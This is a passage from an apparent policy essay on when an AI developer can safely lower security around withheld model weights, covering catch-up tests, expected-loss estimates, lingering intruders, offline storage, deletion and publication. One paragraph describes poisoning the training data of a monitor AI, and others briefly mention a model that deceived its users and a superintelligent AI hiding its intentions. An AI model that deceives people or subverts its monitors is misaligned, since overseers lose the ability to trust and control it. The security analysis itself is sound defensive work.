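Another test is whether the weights are free of secrets that nobody else has, which is hard to prove. Staff can question the model about its training and examine what its structure reveals, but a thief may have better methods or more time. The developer can make the test easier to pass by keeping such secrets out of the training data. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights recommends controlling the use of these secrets in training data from the second of its five security levels upward.

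The developer should also check whether the old model shares weaknesses with its newer products. A thief with no other use for the old model could still use a stolen copy to practise getting past the newer products' safeguards.

If misuse is the main worry, defenders must also be prepared. Good evidence would be the share of hospitals or power companies that have installed the important fixes, or the results of simulated attacks on them using the withheld model. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the developer would need to know whether vaccines and protective equipment were ready. Once an open-weight model fully matches the withheld one, poor preparation no longer makes a theft much worse, but it still matters if the match is only close.

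Outside groups should help run these tests, because the company can spend less on security if the model passes. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given the evaluators METR and SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture, access to its models similar to what its employees have. Outside groups with such access could check a decision to reduce security.

A model that passes can still need protection against sabotage. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that an attacker who cannot smuggle out terabytes of weights may still be able to tamper with a model, because experiments need large amounts of outside data. For example, an attacker could corrupt the data used to train a second AI system that monitors the first. If the company uses the withheld model for its own research, this danger remains even after every rival has matched the model.

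The developer can also reduce security gradually. It makes sense to relax the rules that slow researchers most and keep the protections that are cheap to maintain but took years to build, such as an isolated facility. If a later test shows that the match was incomplete, the developer can restore those rules within days.

### The risk of stepping down too early

Restoring security does not bring back a stolen copy, so relaxing it too early can do far more harm than relaxing it too late. Suppose a developer expects a theft to do only 5 units of damage and lets the yearly chance of theft rise from 1% to 10%. If the true damage is 60 units and the developer takes six months to notice, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.5 × 60, or 3 units. This equals the expected loss from a three-year hold at 1% if the damage stays at its starting level. Relaxing security six months too late means only another six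 months of expensive security and slower research.

Measurements of catch-up are also uncertain enough to create something like lasting damage. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the damage halves every six months and a 30% chance that it never falls. The expected damage at any date is then

0.7 × 100 × 2^(−2t) + 0.3 × 100,

exactly the same as when 30% of the damage is certain to last. The expected loss over ten years is again 3.5 units. A developer that believes its model contains no lasting secrets should therefore still be cautious if it does not trust its estimate of when others will catch up. Unlike real lasting damage, this part can disappear if good tests show that an open-weight model has matched the held one.

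Attackers also lose interest as a model loses value, which is one reason to worry less about late thefts. By Schneier's rule, a thief has no reason to attack once breaking in costs more than the model is worth. If the yearly chance of theft falls in proportion to the damage, the ten-year loss with 30% lasting damage drops from 3.5 units to 1.4.

But lower security also makes breaking in cheaper, which could restore the thief's interest. States may not be very sensitive to price anyway. RAND explains that they maintain and reuse hacking tools across many operations, so one more attack costs far less than developing those tools from scratch. A thief may also want a copy for reasons the developer has not thought of.

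Some attackers may already be inside the developer's network. RAND reports that most advanced intruders, such as state hackers, remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. An intruder that got in during the first month, when the model was most valuable, might be stopped only by the last few layers of security. Removing those layers in the third year could let the intruder take the weights without a new attack. The developer should therefore search thoroughly for intruders before it reduces security.

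### Putting the weights offline, deleting them or releasing them

A withheld model that nobody uses does not need to be online. RAND notes that models usually have to be available through the internet, which makes them hard to isolate. The developer of an unused model can encrypt the weights, store them on a disconnected system and give very few people access. RAND's SL5 sample system keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use, and the hardware RAND considered missing was for production use. An unused model may therefore be much easier to protect at a high level than one that staff work with daily.

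Deletion would end the risk of later thefts, but only if the developer found every copy. Backups, checkpoints and versions adapted for particular tasks could survive, and RAND lists less secure extra copies as one of the ways thieves reach sensitive data. A company that has tracked its copies from the beginning will find them much more easily. Deletion does nothing about a copy already stolen, and a thief with enough chips could still train an equivalent from stolen code and data.

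Deleting a model costs less as a hold goes on if the developer can train a similar one later. At Ord's rate, replacing a $1 billion model would cost $15.6 million after three years. Suppose that a theft at that point would do $3 billion of damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that guarding the weights costs $20 million a year. Keeping the weights then costs $50 million a year, including $30 million of expected damage, so the developer would do better to delete the model and train a replacement if it ever needed one. A company that counted only its own losses might still keep the weights, because most of the expected damage could fall on other people.

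Researchers may have good reasons to keep an old model. They might want to study why it deceived its users, and they need it for new comparisons with open-weight rivals. A verified pause might also legally bar the developer from training a replacement, which would make deletion irreversible in practice. But keeping the weights would be more dangerous during a pause, because rivals would not be catching up. Offline storage under international supervision might be a reasonable compromise.

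Publishing the weights removes the need to guard them, but gives everyone what a theft would give one thief. Before an open-weight model matches the withheld one, publication could be far worse than a theft by a state that keeps its copy secret. Once open-weight models match all of its dangerous abilities, publication adds little danger. A developer that instead sells access over the internet keeps its safeguards, but still has to guard the weights on an online system with many users.

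Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats criminal hacking with open-weight models as less worrying because society can respond once the harm appears, whereas a superintelligent AI could hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. Companies would suffer expensive attacks, and governments might then ban open-weight models. But a ban would not recall models that people had already downloaded, so this argument fits a model that causes costly, repairable harm better than one that could help someone start an epidemic.

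### Separate levels for ideas and weights

The methods behind a withheld model can gain or lose value on a different schedule from its weights. RAND therefore uses separate scales for the two. In its example, a company protects its weights at level 4 but its algorithmic insights at level 2, because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. RAND also advises companies to consider how long an insight will stay valuable when deciding how much to spend on protecting it.

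Suppose a rival publishes the held model's main training method in month 6, but no open-weight model matches its abilities until month 18. The developer can stop guarding the method after six months, but has to guard the weights for another year. The reverse can also happen. If a rival with more computing power publishes an equally good model in month 12 without discovering the method, the stolen model adds little as a tool, but the method could still improve the thief's later models.

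In that second case, the developer may also have to keep the weights secure, because they can reveal some of the methods used to make the model. RAND designed its insight levels as additions to the weight levels for a similar reason. A company that wants to protect an insight must first protect the models that contain it, then add controls on documents, conversations and staff.

Those extra controls are hard to maintain for years. At level 4, RAND's measures for protecting insights include strict rules on foreign travel and a requirement that staff report certain personal relationships. At level 5, staff could not work on the protected insights from home and might have to live on site. A company could apply such rules only to the few people who know its most valuable and longest-lasting methods, and divide the work so that nobody knows every method.

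A company would have to introduce the rules before research on those methods begins. It can move an old model's weights to an offline system in the second year of a hold, but by then some of the researchers who developed the model's methods may work for a competitor.
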